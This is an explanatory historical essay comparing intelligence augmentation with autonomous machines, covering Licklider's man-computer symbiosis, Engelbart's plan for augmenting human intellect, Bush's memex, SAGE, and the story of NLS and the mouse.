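# Man-computer symbiosis and intelligence augmentation as an alternative to autonomous machines

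## How does augmenting a person differ from building an autonomous machine?

Intelligence augmentation is the use of tools, especially computers, to improve a person's ability to understand and solve problems. The person still asks the questions, judges the answers and decides what to do. An autonomous machine chooses and carries out its own steps. The same hardware can serve either purpose, so the difference is mostly in how the person and the machine divide the work.

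Around 1960, when hardly anyone used a computer the way people do now, three researchers described ways for machines to raise human intellectual power. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a partnership in which a person and a computer think through a problem together as it unfolds. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) planned to improve people's tools, language, methods and training as one system. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described an "intelligence amplifier", a device that does far more selecting among possible answers than its designer did in building it.

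### Computers in the 1950s

Most people who needed a computer in the 1950s never touched it. Under a system called batch processing, they punched a program onto cards and handed the deck to the staff of a computing centre, who ran many people's decks one after another and later returned a printout. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) describes this system at MIT in the early 1960s. A small auxiliary computer copied the cards to magnetic tape. The main machine, a large IBM computer, read one job at a time from that tape, gave it the whole memory until it finished or overran its time estimate, and wrote the results to a second tape for the small computer to print. MIT had the machine for one eight-hour shift a day, some forty other New England colleges and universities shared another, and IBM kept the third.

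A machine of this class cost about 3.5 million dollars, and batch processing kept it busy while people waited. A program seldom works the first time, and every mistake meant a correction, a new submission and another wait. In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) estimated that each bug usually took several hours, if not a full day, to remove. At a day each, a program with ten mistakes found one at a time would take two working weeks to debug. Corbató and his colleagues also thought that the rate of exchange between people and large computers had changed little in a decade, and had sometimes got worse, because faster machines led people to write longer programs with more errors. A programmer could debug at the machine instead, but then it stood largely idle while he thought.

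Licklider illustrated the delay with a commander who uses a computer to direct a battle. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The battle is over by the time he receives the result, twenty feet of paper covered in numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

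Besides the delay, Licklider complained that the programmer had to foresee every alternative before the run began, a problem that faster service would not have solved. If an unforeseen alternative came up, the whole process stopped until someone extended the program. A computer of this kind suited people who already knew exactly what they wanted to ask.

The main exception to the waiting was military. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Air Force asked MIT for help with a defence against bombers. The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in which hundreds of radars sent their readings over telephone lines to computers in regional direction centres. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the university set up for this work, the first of these computers became operational in July 1958, the system was fully deployed in 1963 with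 24 direction centres, and the project cost more than the Manhattan Project.

*Sage*, a 1957 paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes a direction center run by more than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen, most of them at consoles connected directly to the computer. An operator watched aircraft tracks on a map of the sector, displayed on a 19-inch tube and refreshed every two and a half seconds. He pressed keys to call up other displays, and requested information often came back within several seconds. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, he could also point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen and assign it an identification number.

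The computer merged the radar reports into one picture, tracked the aircraft and guided the weapons by itself. In one trial of the prototype, it sent steering commands to the autopilot of a B-26, and the pilot, once he had sighted the target, let the autopilot finish the interception. Everett and colleagues gave people the tasks they thought people did better: recognising certain patterns, passing information on by telephone or radio, and above all making tactical judgments, such as which aircraft were hostile and which weapons to commit. The computer could also reject an operator's request, and a small second tube on his console then displayed the reason.

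SAGE removed the delay only for its operators, and it did much less about the other limit. A program of 75,000 instructions governed the automatic work. Operators could choose among displays and have some prepared specially, but they could not ask a question the programmers had not provided for. Licklider had a low opinion of large control systems in which people mainly did the work that had proved infeasible to automate. He called them "semi-automatic" systems that had set out to be fully automatic and fallen short. He did not name SAGE in that passage, though its name stands for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.

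### Bush's memex

The idea of a person thinking at a desk with a machine is older than SAGE and did not begin with computers. In *As We May Think*, an article for *The Atlantic Monthly*, Vannevar Bush (1945) described a future device he called the memex. Bush had directed American scientific research during the war, and he worried that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could use. He blamed much of this problem on indexes. A library files each item in one place, under a letter or a number, so a reader has to trace it through class and subclass and then start again for the next one. He thought the mind works by association, jumping from one item to another that the first suggests.

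The memex was to be a desk with slanting translucent screens on top, a keyboard, and some buttons and levers. Inside, on microfilm, it would hold its owner's books, periodicals, letters and notes. The owner would type a code to bring up a book's title page, then push a lever to the right to turn the pages, or further right to turn ten or a hundred at a time. These features only made it a faster library, and Bush considered the essential feature to be a way of tying items together. The owner would put two pages side by side on the screens, name the connection and tap a key. After that, pressing a button while viewing either page would bring up the other. A series of such links made a trail.

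Bush gave the example of a memex owner who wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently outperformed the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, then adds other items and his own comments to the trail. When the elasticity of the materials turns out to matter, he starts a side trail through textbooks and tables of physical constants. Years later, in a conversation about people who resist innovations, he brings the trail back up and photographs it for a friend, who puts the copy into his own memex.

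In this story the man does all the thinking about bows, as Bush intended. "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," he wrote, and he reserved machines for thought that was essentially repetitive. But he defined repetitive thought broadly. He saw an opening for a machine wherever thought ran for a time along an accepted groove, and he expected devices that would take a set of premises and draw conclusion after conclusion by formal logic. The person would still choose the data and the process to apply. This division works only if one can tell in advance where the repetitive part ends, and Bush offered no test for that.

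### Four ways to dispatch an ambulance

The memex and SAGE both put a person in front of a screen, but the person does quite different work in each. To see the differences, suppose a city runs its ambulances from a control room, where a dispatcher takes emergency calls and sends out crews. The city could use a computer there in any of four ways.

- The computer only shows a map. Calls and ambulances appear on it, and the dispatcher picks a crew and radios the order.
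- The computer proposes and the dispatcher steers. It ranks the crews by likely arrival time. She can ask what would happen to cover in the north of the city if she sent the first one, change an assumption and see a new ranking at once. No ambulance moves until she gives the order.
- The computer dispatches and a person watches. It picks the crew and sends the order itself, and the person can countermand it.
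- The computer runs the service alone. People have told it beforehand what counts as good service, and perhaps they look at the figures every month, but nobody follows the calls.

Suppose a flood closed a bridge an hour ago and nobody has entered this into the computer. A man on the far bank has chest pains, and the nearest crew is on the near one. The dispatcher with the map has heard about the closure over the radio, so she sends a crew from the man's side of the river, but she has to estimate driving times in her head and may get them wrong on a busy night. The dispatcher whose computer makes proposals sees the wrong crew at the top of the list. She marks the bridge as closed, which corrects the ranking for this call and every later one. Where the computer dispatches while a person watches, the ambulance is already heading for the closed bridge, and the patient depends on the watcher spotting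 one bad order among many good ones within a minute or so. Where the computer runs the service alone, the crew learns that the bridge is closed only when it gets there.

The flood example favors the dispatcher. On a night when forty calls arrive in ten minutes and all the roads are open, a computer that needs her approval for each order may lose time that a computer acting by itself would save, and her own mistakes also affect the result. Which arrangement serves patients better depends on how often something happens that the computer has no data about, how much harm a short delay does, and how well the dispatcher and the computer each handle ordinary calls.

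The difference lies in who makes each decision. With the map or the proposals, the dispatcher chooses the ambulance and the computer helps her choose better, which is augmentation. Once the computer sends the crews, the city has automated the task, meaning that a machine now does what a person used to do. By the definition at the start, a dispatching computer is an autonomous machine even while somebody watches it. The watcher may limit the damage it does, but she no longer makes the individual decisions. This distinction is harder to apply in a control room than on paper. If a dispatcher approves every proposal without looking at it, the system is dispatching automatically, even though the software hasn't changed.

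A single system can also combine augmentation and automation. SAGE tracked aircraft automatically under human supervision and left the commitment of weapons to officers, and Licklider mentions that its computers also suggested courses of action. SAGE therefore combined at least two of the four designs. Bush's memex is closest to the map because it stores, finds and shows information but never recommends anything.

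### Three authors and two historical claims

Licklider had in mind the computer that proposes and the dispatcher who steers, with the two responding to each other as quickly as colleagues in conversation. Engelbart also kept the dispatcher in command, but his computer, which he called a "clerk", is more like a very capable map that calculates on request. He would have redesigned her vocabulary, procedures and training along with the computer. Ashby's amplifier is closest to the service that runs alone, because people would define what counts as a good answer and the machine would select one.

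The cooperative ideal of Licklider and Engelbart is said to have dominated computing in the decades that followed and to have displaced an older fear that machines would take over from people. The two claims need separate evidence, because engineers could have built cooperative machines for decades while the public, or the engineers themselves, went on worrying about autonomous ones.

Little evidence supported either claim when the proposals appeared. Licklider wrote in 1960 that no man-computer symbiosis yet existed, and most users were still submitting their programs on punched cards. He was also less reassuring about machines taking over than his title suggests. He thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded them "dominance in the distant future of cerebration". His argument for partnership concerned the years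 before that happened, which he thought might number ten or five hundred.

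## What did Licklider mean by man-computer symbiosis?

Licklider took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it means a close union of two unlike organisms. For example, only a small wasp pollinates the fig tree, and the wasp's larvae live and feed in the tree's ovary, so the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the wasp needs the tree for food. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would become just as tightly coupled and together think in ways no brain could alone.

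Licklider studied hearing, and in 1957 he left MIT for Bolt Beranek and Newman, a firm of acoustic consultants, partly to learn digital computing. In the memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, his MIT colleague Fano traces the 1960 paper to what Licklider learned there and to his trouble building scientific models with the tools of the day. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, Licklider (1988) remembered being one of very few people who then sat at a computer console for four or five hours a day.

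### What symbiosis is not

Licklider borrowed the phrase "mechanically extended man" from J. D. North, who had written about it for a British aircraft company in 1954. In such a system the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine extends his reach or his sight, as a crane or a telescope does. Licklider did not count this as symbiosis because it involves only one kind of organism, with equipment attached. By that standard Bush's memex is also an extension, since it only fetches what its owner has linked.

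In the semi-automatic systems that Licklider disliked, people are there more to help the machines than to be helped by them.

Artificial intelligence differs from both because it aims at a machine that thinks without a human partner. Licklider took the early results seriously, citing Herbert Gelernter's program, which proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. Other programs played chess or recognised patterns, each in a narrow area, and he thought the "general problem solver" of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw might loosen that restriction. He counted himself among the enthusiasts but disagreed with the others about what to build in the meantime.

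### Finding the question, and keeping up with events

Licklider's first aim was to have computers help people formulate problems. A user who could think a problem through in advance did not need symbiosis, but for many problems this is very hard. Licklider expected people to solve these faster by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in their reasoning or revealing unexpected results. He thought other problems could not even be formulated without a computer's help.

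Licklider's second aim was to let people use computers for thinking that has to keep pace with events. He imagined a commander who gets his answer after the battle is over, and real officers faced similar delays. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes Les Earnest, who worked on Air Force intelligence systems, about a database at Strategic Air Command headquarters. Clerks punched incoming reports onto cards, then checked, corrected and rechecked them, so the data was about three days old when it became available. Much of it was useful for only a few hours, and the intelligence officers kept using paper. Earnest wrote this in 1999, long after the events, but the delay he describes is what one would expect from batch processing.

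Licklider called the two aims closely related, but a system can meet one without the other. SAGE answered its operators within seconds but gave them no way to ask a new question. Help with formulation is harder to provide, and people still argue about when it arrived. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI collaboration, presents a recent case in which researchers made a discovery with an AI system as the realisation of Licklider's vision. The review bases that judgment on this one case, which concerns formulation, not speed.

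### The 1957 self-study

This assumes that a computer would help if it could take part in thinking. Licklider saw that the assumption needed support, but he could find no study that timed the mental work of scientists or engineers the way factories timed manual work. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what one "moderately technical person", himself, did during the hours he regarded as work.

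About 85 percent of Licklider's "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent much more time finding information than digesting it. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, he had to calculate for several hours because no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. Once the results were comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds. In a 1988 interview he described a similar episode with a colleague's data. Nobody could see the pattern until the two men drew heavy blobs over the data points, laid about a hundred graph sheets on the floor of a university building and looked down from a mezzanine.

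Licklider also noticed that, to an embarrassing extent, he chose which questions to work on by how much clerical labour they involved. This may matter more than the 85 percent, because it means a computer could change what people attempt as well as how fast they finish.

The evidence for Licklider's figure is thin. His only subject was himself, which he admitted was an inadequate sample, and he said he hoped he was not typical but feared he was. Fano calls the analysis "detailed and lengthy", but Licklider wrote that he dropped his detailed plan because record-keeping soon became his main activity. He published no log and no categories, so nobody can check where he drew the line between thinking and getting ready to think, and the line may not be sharp. In 1988 he remarked that one often knew how the work would come out before finishing it, which suggests that some of the thinking happened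 during the plotting.

Even if the 85 percent figure is right, the time saved depends on how much of that work a computer can take over. If it did all of it instantly, a hundred-hour project would take fifteen hours, almost seven times as fast. If it did half instantly, and the user lost no time giving instructions, the project would still take 57.5 hours. Licklider knew that the difficulty was giving the computer instructions, since nobody could foresee the order of the clerical steps. He still recalled expecting interactive computing to multiply productivity by two, three, four or even ten. The self-study could not justify a tenfold gain unless the computer also improved the remaining 15 percent.

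### Who does what

Licklider divided the work between people and computers according to how they differ. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" who have many channels active at once and can change their plans when they learn something new. Computers were fast and accurate but did only one or a few elementary operations at a time, as their programs prescribed. The psychologist Paul Fitts had drawn up a well-known list of such differences in 1951. Licklider said that his own comparison would need many qualifications to be strictly correct.

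In the partnership, people set the goals, form hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They also remember, for example, that somebody did relevant work around 1947, and roughly which journals might have printed it. They handle events too improbable for programmers to have provided for, because there are many such events and the chance that one of them will happen is often large. The computer turns hypotheses into testable models, runs simulations, converts data, draws graphs and looks things up. It can make elementary evaluations of proposed actions when there is enough data for statistical analysis. It also does some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but there it has "a clearly secondary status".

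The comparison of the six speech experiments shows how this might work. The researcher asks for all six results on one graph. The computer finds that the definitions differ and offers a conversion, which he approves or replaces with another. One curve looks wrong to him, and he remembers that this experimenter used unusual listeners. He asks for the graph without that curve and sees a relation he had not thought to test. The computer has done nearly all the labour, while he has made every judgment that guided the work. Licklider expected this division to be less clear in many tasks. If the person and the computer both find the same precedent and arrive at the same plan, it is hard to separate their contributions afterwards.

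In the most important item on the list, Licklider wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivation "at least in the early years", but he did not say what would happen after that.

### What had to exist first

The equipment for such a session did not exist in 1960. Licklider named five obstacles, and engineers overcame them at very different times.

**Sharing the computer.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait while one person thought, so it had to divide its time among many users. Licklider and his colleagues soon built a small time-sharing system at Bolt Beranek and Newman. He recalled that they gave each of four users a quarter of the screen, mostly to prove it could be done. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), a history of his later work at the Pentagon, reports that the firm launched a commercial service through a subsidiary in 1963.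 Licklider also imagined "thinking centers" that would combine a library with shared computers and be linked to one another by telecommunication lines. He expected them in ten or fifteen years. The Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, connected its first computers in 1969.

Storing a sizable part of the technical literature would have taken billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, cost billions of dollars. Licklider proposed storing only the numbers and references and leaving the rest in books. His library project, which began in 1961, could store about three short articles. He wanted some of the memory to be permanent, including a "published" kind that the computer could read but not alter. The CD-ROM, which held about five billion bits, provided this kind of memory in the mid-1980s.

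**Memory organisation.** A computer also has to find what it has stored without reading through everything. Licklider's example was the "trie", invented by his colleague Edward Fredkin. To look up the word "man", the computer starts at a table with one cell for each letter. The cell for M contains the address of a second table, the cell for A in that table leads to a third, and the cell for N there leads to an end marker and the stored item. "Mane" and "manual" share the first three steps, so the computer stores those steps only once. Someone who searches for "Egan, J. P." and finds nothing can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James". Retrieval by name became routine within a couple of decades. Licklider also wanted retrieval by pattern, for users with only a rough idea of what they were looking for, but ordinary users had little of this before the web search engines of the 1990s.

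Licklider thought the gap between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. FORTRAN and ALGOL, programming languages of the late 1950s, had narrowed it, but instructions to a computer still specified a course, meaning every step and its order, whereas instructions to a person specified a goal and some way to tell when he had reached it. For example, someone traveling from Boston to Los Angeles keeps reducing the remaining distance without carrying a complete list of turns.

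Licklider saw two ways to let people instruct computers by goals. The simpler was to prepare many small programs that a user could call by name and string together like words. Unix, a 1970s operating system, offered something close to this, although users still had to choose the sequence. The more ambitious was a program that works out its own procedure for reaching a stated goal. In 1960 this had been demonstrated only in principle, and it became practical only with large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text. As late as April 2025, Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues wrote in *Symbiotic AI* that users would "soon" be able simply to convey their intentions. Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, describes computing without fixed applications, in which a language model interprets what a person wants and generates the software on the spot. The paper is conceptual and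 does not measure how often the software matches the intention.

Once a computer accepts goals, though, it chooses its own steps, which is how an autonomous machine differs from an aid. Letting people state goals, the remedy for Licklider's most serious obstacle, can therefore also turn the computer from a partner into a replacement. If an ambulance dispatcher tells her computer "send crew four by the north bridge", she has made the decision herself. If she says "get help to the man with chest pains", the computer decides which crew goes and by what route. She can keep control by giving small goals and checking each proposal, but this takes some of the time that stating goals was supposed to save.

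**Input and output.** In 1960, few computers gave users a better way to communicate with them than an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both write, so that the user could sketch a rough graph and the computer would redraw it accurately. Ivan Sutherland came close in 1963 with Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen with a light pen. But it ran on the TX-2, an experimental MIT computer that was not set up for time-sharing. Kita points out that the early shared systems could not support intensive use of displays, so for some years users could rarely have both a good screen and an affordable share of a computer. Personal computers with graphical screens brought the two together during the 1980s.

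Licklider thought company presidents would want a computer only as a hobby, because business moves slowly enough for briefings. But he thought military commanders would need to talk to one, since they might have ten minutes to make a critical decision and nobody could take them away from their work to learn typing. He estimated that a useful speech recognition system would need about 2,000 words and that one might be ready in about five years, provided people spoke clearly. It took longer, and dictation programs with much larger vocabularies reached ordinary buyers only in the 1990s. Typing did prove to be an obstacle for commanders. In 1988 Licklider recalled that Sutherland, who succeeded him at the Pentagon, had to put a console in a room big enough for one person, because admirals would not touch the keys while junior officers watched.

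### Why the partnership was temporary

Licklider did not expect symbiosis to be the final form of complex systems. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. That left twenty years, of which he allowed five to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he thought the fifteen might turn out to be "10 or 500".

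The 1980 date came from the study group, and Licklider gave no reasons for it. It also referred to military problems, a lower bar than outdoing the brain in most of its functions, which he thought possible in the long run. His own estimate of five years to develop the symbiosis was far too short. Time-sharing arrived within that time, but by 1980 neither the full partnership nor the machines expected to end it existed. Computers that accept goals in ordinary language took about sixty years.

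Licklider's later account suggests that he meant the concession, even though he said he made it to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. In 1988 he said that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, had tended to see interaction with computers as a convenient way to write AI programs. He had expected a considerable "interval" before "machines taking over", during which working with the computer would be "of the essence". This recollection came 28 years after the paper but agrees with it.

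Later writers sometimes leave out the time limit Licklider placed on symbiosis. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) summarises him as proposing that future intelligent systems would emerge through human-computer partnership "rather than autonomous machine intelligence alone". That is accurate for the interim period he described, but he conceded dominance in the distant future to "machines alone".

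The time limit follows from Licklider's argument. The partnership is useful because each side does well what the other does badly, so it becomes less useful as machines learn to do the human part. Licklider claimed that a person and a computer together would do much better than a person alone, but not that they would do better than any future machine alone. The wasp and the fig tree need each other permanently, but Licklider's computer needs a person only until someone can build one that sets its own goals and judges its own results. He gave no reason for keeping people involved after that.

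## How did Engelbart plan to augment the human intellect?

Engelbart, unlike Licklider, set no time limit on the partnership between people and computers. He thought that tools, vocabulary, methods and training limited most people's intellectual work, and he doubted that a lack of intelligence did. He expected all four to keep improving as long as any discipline that could contribute, from engineering to the social sciences, kept advancing. He thought the gains might compare with those in personal travel since the days of the horse and the sailing boat.

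Engelbart was an electronics technician in the Navy before he became an electrical engineer. Engelbart (1986) traced his commitment to augmenting the intellect to early 1951. He set out his plan in a 1962 report for the Air Force, written at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California. He defined augmenting the intellect as helping people understand and solve problems faster and better, and solve problems that had seemed insoluble. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers, which might last twenty minutes or twenty years.

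### A person and his means

Engelbart began by observing that people in modern societies are already heavily augmented. Someone with an equally good brain who had never come across cars, libraries or telephones could not drive through traffic, request a book or call a committee meeting, because they would lack the aids that a culture builds up over time. Engelbart sorted these aids into four kinds.

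- **Artifacts** are physical objects that provide comfort or help people handle things and symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- **Language** is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols he attaches to them.
- **Methodology** is the set of methods and strategies with which he organises his work toward a goal.
- **Training** brings his skill with the other three to the point where they are of practical use.

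Engelbart wanted engineers to redesign the whole of what he called the H-LAM/T system, a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained, because a change in one part has value only through what it lets the other parts do. An office that buys computers but keeps its old procedures has changed only its artifacts. He accepted Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplification", provided that the amplified intelligence belonged to the system and not to the person's brain.

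An H-LAM/T system does large jobs by combining small ones. To issue a memo, a person plans it, develops the subject, composes the text, makes copies and distributes them. Each of these jobs breaks down into smaller ones, down to single pencil strokes and muscle movements. Someone also has to choose the right step at the right time and keep track of progress, which Engelbart called the executive capability. In complicated work, directing the steps can be harder than doing them. He compared this arrangement to a pyramid of contractors who each plan, subcontract and supervise, with one overworked person doing the thinking for all of them. Even a computer that only lightened this supervision would free much of the person's attention for the problem itself.

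Because the capabilities form a hierarchy, a small improvement near the bottom can change everything above it. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader attached. The writer sweeps the reader over a printed line, and the machine types the line again, much as people now copy and paste. At first this only saves retyping. Then the writer begins to draft in any order and rearrange the text afterwards. Since changes are now easy to make, he keeps more elaborate notes, which let him manage more complicated projects. A test of retyping speed would not measure most of these gains.

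### Four stages and a brick

Engelbart wanted the computer to do for symbols in general what the imaginary typewriter did for lines of text. He described this as the fourth stage in the growth of human thinking. In the first, people handle concepts without words. For example, a man lets a door swing shut, pictures the person behind him carrying hot coffee and sticky pastries, and reaches back to catch the door. In the second, people let symbols stand for concepts, so a shepherd can remember the number 27 instead of the face of every sheep. In the third, they move symbols outside their heads with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper. In the fourth, a person directs a computer to store, move and transform the symbols in front of him. Engelbart thought nobody could foresee what people would do with this, just as nobody without writing could have foreseen long division or the bar graph.

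To explain why the change would go deep, Engelbart drew on the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who had argued that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart proposed that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He called this the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis. If both hypotheses are true, a computer would affect thought both directly and through the language that develops around it. Engelbart mentioned the objection that a language will adapt whenever people often need a concept it expresses badly, but he still leaned toward Whorf's view.

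Engelbart found it simpler to test the hypothesis by making writing harder than by making it easier, so he fastened a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and ordinary handwriting. The brick made writing slower and less precise, hurrying made the letters larger, and writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm. He then imagined a civilisation that had never had a better pencil than this. Its governments and merchants would have kept records differently, fewer people would have tried out difficult ideas on paper, and the script would have used fewer movements.

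The test shows that writing with a pencil weighed down by a brick is slow and tiring, which was already obvious. The hypothesis is about thinking, but the participants did not have to think anything through. Engelbart did not report how many people wrote with the brick, and people's first attempts are a poor guide to how they would write after years of practice, let alone to how a language would develop over centuries. A better test would have compared the reasoning of two groups working on the same hard problem, one with ordinary pencils and one with bricks. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), the version published as a book chapter, drops the brick. It keeps a thought experiment about how a cheap pocket device that displays a dictionary definition within three seconds would change vocabulary, schools and organisations.

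His plan did not need the hypothesis, only the weaker claim that people attempt harder work when handling symbols takes less effort. Licklider admitted that he chose his research questions partly by how much clerical work they involved, which supports that claim, though it is only one man's account.

### The augmented architect

Engelbart's main illustration is an invented architect who works at a screen about three feet on a side. He communicates with his computer, the "clerk", through a small keyboard and a pointer. The screen shows a steep hillside with a road above it and the trees he wants to keep. When he points at two spots, the screen shows the distance and the difference in height between them. He specifies an excavation, a six-inch floor slab and concrete walls eight feet high, looks at the result and moves the whole building five feet. Later he checks whether the windows might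 dazzle drivers, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He also gives the clerk a list of the people who will use the building and their daily movements, and it shows him where they will get in each other's way.

The architect uses all four means. The screen and the clerk are artifacts. The lists of specifications, which he keeps revising and linking together, serve as his language. His method is to work from the site to the outer form, then the rooms and finally the people in them, and his training lets him type with one hand while he points with the other. He makes every design decision. He can store the whole design, including his reasoning, on tape, so that a builder or a client can explore it and add notes.

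The division of work is less clear in a longer story near the middle of the report. A worker named Joe asks his computer to help him name and define a new category. For about a minute the computer displays questions and Joe answers them, and then it suggests two names and a definition. Joe remarks that the computer is in "the executive seat" during this process. He started it and can reject the result, but the computer chooses the steps, a task Engelbart had counted among a person's most demanding. Engelbart did not discuss how much of this work the computer could take over before Joe became the assistant. The Computer History Museum draws a stark contrast between Engelbart and the AI researchers of his day, who wanted to build a separate intelligence. That is a fair account of his aim, but he also listed artificial intelligence among the fields from which his laboratory should borrow.

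### Tools for making better tools

Engelbart expected each improvement to make further improvements possible. A person with better ways to display and rearrange symbols can form better concepts. Those concepts let him devise procedures he could not have organised before, including better ways to handle symbols, and the cycle starts again. Engelbart called this regeneration. He complained that most people who thought about computer aids pictured only the first improvement.

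How much such a loop yields depends on whether later rounds bring gains as large as the first. If every round makes a group 10 percent more effective, the group will be about 2.6 times as effective after ten rounds. If the first round brings 10 percent and each later one brings half as much as the one before, the total gain will stay below 22 percent. Engelbart had no data to tell these cases apart, so he proposed to try the loop.

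Engelbart wanted to begin with computer programmers. A programmer can do large, realistic tasks alone and without a library of reference material, which simplifies experiments. Programs have an exact syntax, so a computer can do useful work on them, and a finished program either runs or does not. Programmers were also used to computers and already worked near them. The deciding reason was that the researchers would have to write programs themselves, so any tool that helped programmers would speed up the research that produced it. This strategy became known as bootstrapping. As the Doug Engelbart Institute describes it, the better people get at solving problems together, the better they get at improving how they do it.

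Engelbart had earlier recommended controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he preferred to let a group of four to six people simply work on getting better at whatever programming their research required. He thought that if the tools worked, the gain would be obvious without refined measurements, and that if it wasn't obvious after a year or so, the group could add more science. This let the work start quickly, but the same people built, used and judged the system. They could tell whether it helped them, but were badly placed to tell whether it would help someone who had not spent years building it.

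### The mouse and its rivals

Engelbart began to receive money for his own laboratory in 1963, and his group built the oN-Line System, or NLS, for writing, organising and linking text on a screen. As he had planned, they used it for their own work, and by 1967 they had been writing all their proposals and reports and most of their internal memos in it for two years. Every paragraph, and often every sentence, had a number such as 1b3a that showed its place in an outline. Users could refer to the number to move or change the text.

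The user had to point at a word before doing anything to it. In a 1967 paper with Engelbart and Berman, the engineer William English compared pointing devices. The group's own device, the mouse, was a wooden box two by three by four inches, with a switch on top and two wheels set at right angles underneath. Moving the box over the table turned the wheels, which moved a mark on the screen. About five inches of travel took the mark from one edge to the other. The other devices were a light pen held up to the screen, a joystick, a tracing arm called the Grafacon, and a lever under the desk that the user pushed with his knee.

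Each trial imitated real work at the keyboard. A block of nine x's, or of nine five-letter "words" of x's, appeared somewhere on the screen. The subject pressed the space bar with his right hand, reached for the device, moved the mark to the middle of the block and pressed a switch. English timed the reach and the pointing separately and, in a second set of results, added a time penalty for errors. Eight experienced subjects practised for about two minutes with each device, selected 32 single characters and 32 words, and later repeated the tests with the devices in reverse order. Three people who had never used the system selected 80 characters with each device without practising first.

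The experienced subjects were faster and more accurate with the mouse than with any other device they tried. The three beginners did better with the knee lever and the light pen. The knee lever was fastest for them, largely because they did not have to move a hand to reach it. English built the knee lever too late for the experienced group's full test, but in a few check runs it was slower and less accurate than the mouse. The joystick came last for everyone. Starting distance from the target made no clear difference, because reaching for the device and settling on the exact character took much longer than crossing the screen.

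English was cautious about these results. The light pen had a clumsy holder and the joystick a badly chosen control program, so a better version of either might have done better. Some of the experienced subjects had also used the devices often, in a laboratory that had invented one of them. He thought it unrealistic to call one device better than another, since so much depended on the rest of the system. Two later summaries were shorter and left out the beginners. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968), by Engelbart and English, reported that the mouse had proved better than a light pen or joystick "within our techniques of interaction". Card, English and Burr (1978) described it as the fastest device in the study.

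### The demonstration and the decline

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco, working by remote link with his laboratory in Menlo Park, where Stewart Brand helped with the cameras. He edited text, followed links and ran programs, with a mouse in his right hand and a five-key pad under his left. The audience could see his face and his screen together. In *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), Charles Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, remembers the audience as spellbound. The demonstration showed that the equipment worked and that a practised user could move through information very quickly. It did not test the 1962 hypothesis, because Engelbart had designed the system himself and nobody compared his work with anyone else's.

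The laboratory had about thirty people by 1969. One of them, Engelbart's student David Evans, complained that NLS was still a "highly developed monologue support system". Engelbart had promised teamwork, and a story in his 1962 report describes three people with linked screens who are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without computers, a figure he invented. He saw a chance to build this kind of teamwork on the Arpanet. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and one of his sponsors, was planning the network. In April 1967 he volunteered to run the network's information centre, and his staff were unhappy when he told them.

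Engelbart hoped the people who used the information centre would move on to NLS, but most of the network's computer scientists wanted at most a reference library. Bardini and Friedewald describe how his group had built mail and a permanent archive called the Journal, which collected more than 30,000 entries in five years, but hardly anybody outside the laboratory used them because simpler mail programs were available. Richard Watson, who joined the staff in this period, found that people at other sites regarded the laboratory as something of a joke. He wrote in 1973 that the laboratory had missed some of the network's needs because it had looked at them through NLS. Researchers were also constantly changing the system, while the information centre needed it to be stable. Bootstrapping had worked while the builders were also the users, but it gave little guidance on building for other people.

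Several of the best engineers, including English and Jeff Rulifson, had already left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox PARC, a new corporate research centre nearby. In January 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into four groups that had to meet for at least two hours a week to discuss themselves and the organisation. Staff complained of unclear goals and of being surprised by decisions he had worked out alone. One group brought in est, a commercial self-awareness seminar, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald base their account of what happened next on a fictionalised one that Jacques Vallée published in 1982, which they believe reports real events. Mark Bernstein (2024), in *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's book on Engelbart, is uncomfortable with this kind of evidence but notes that the group's electronic records support it. The complaints about goals and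 leadership are better supported because they come from the Journal.

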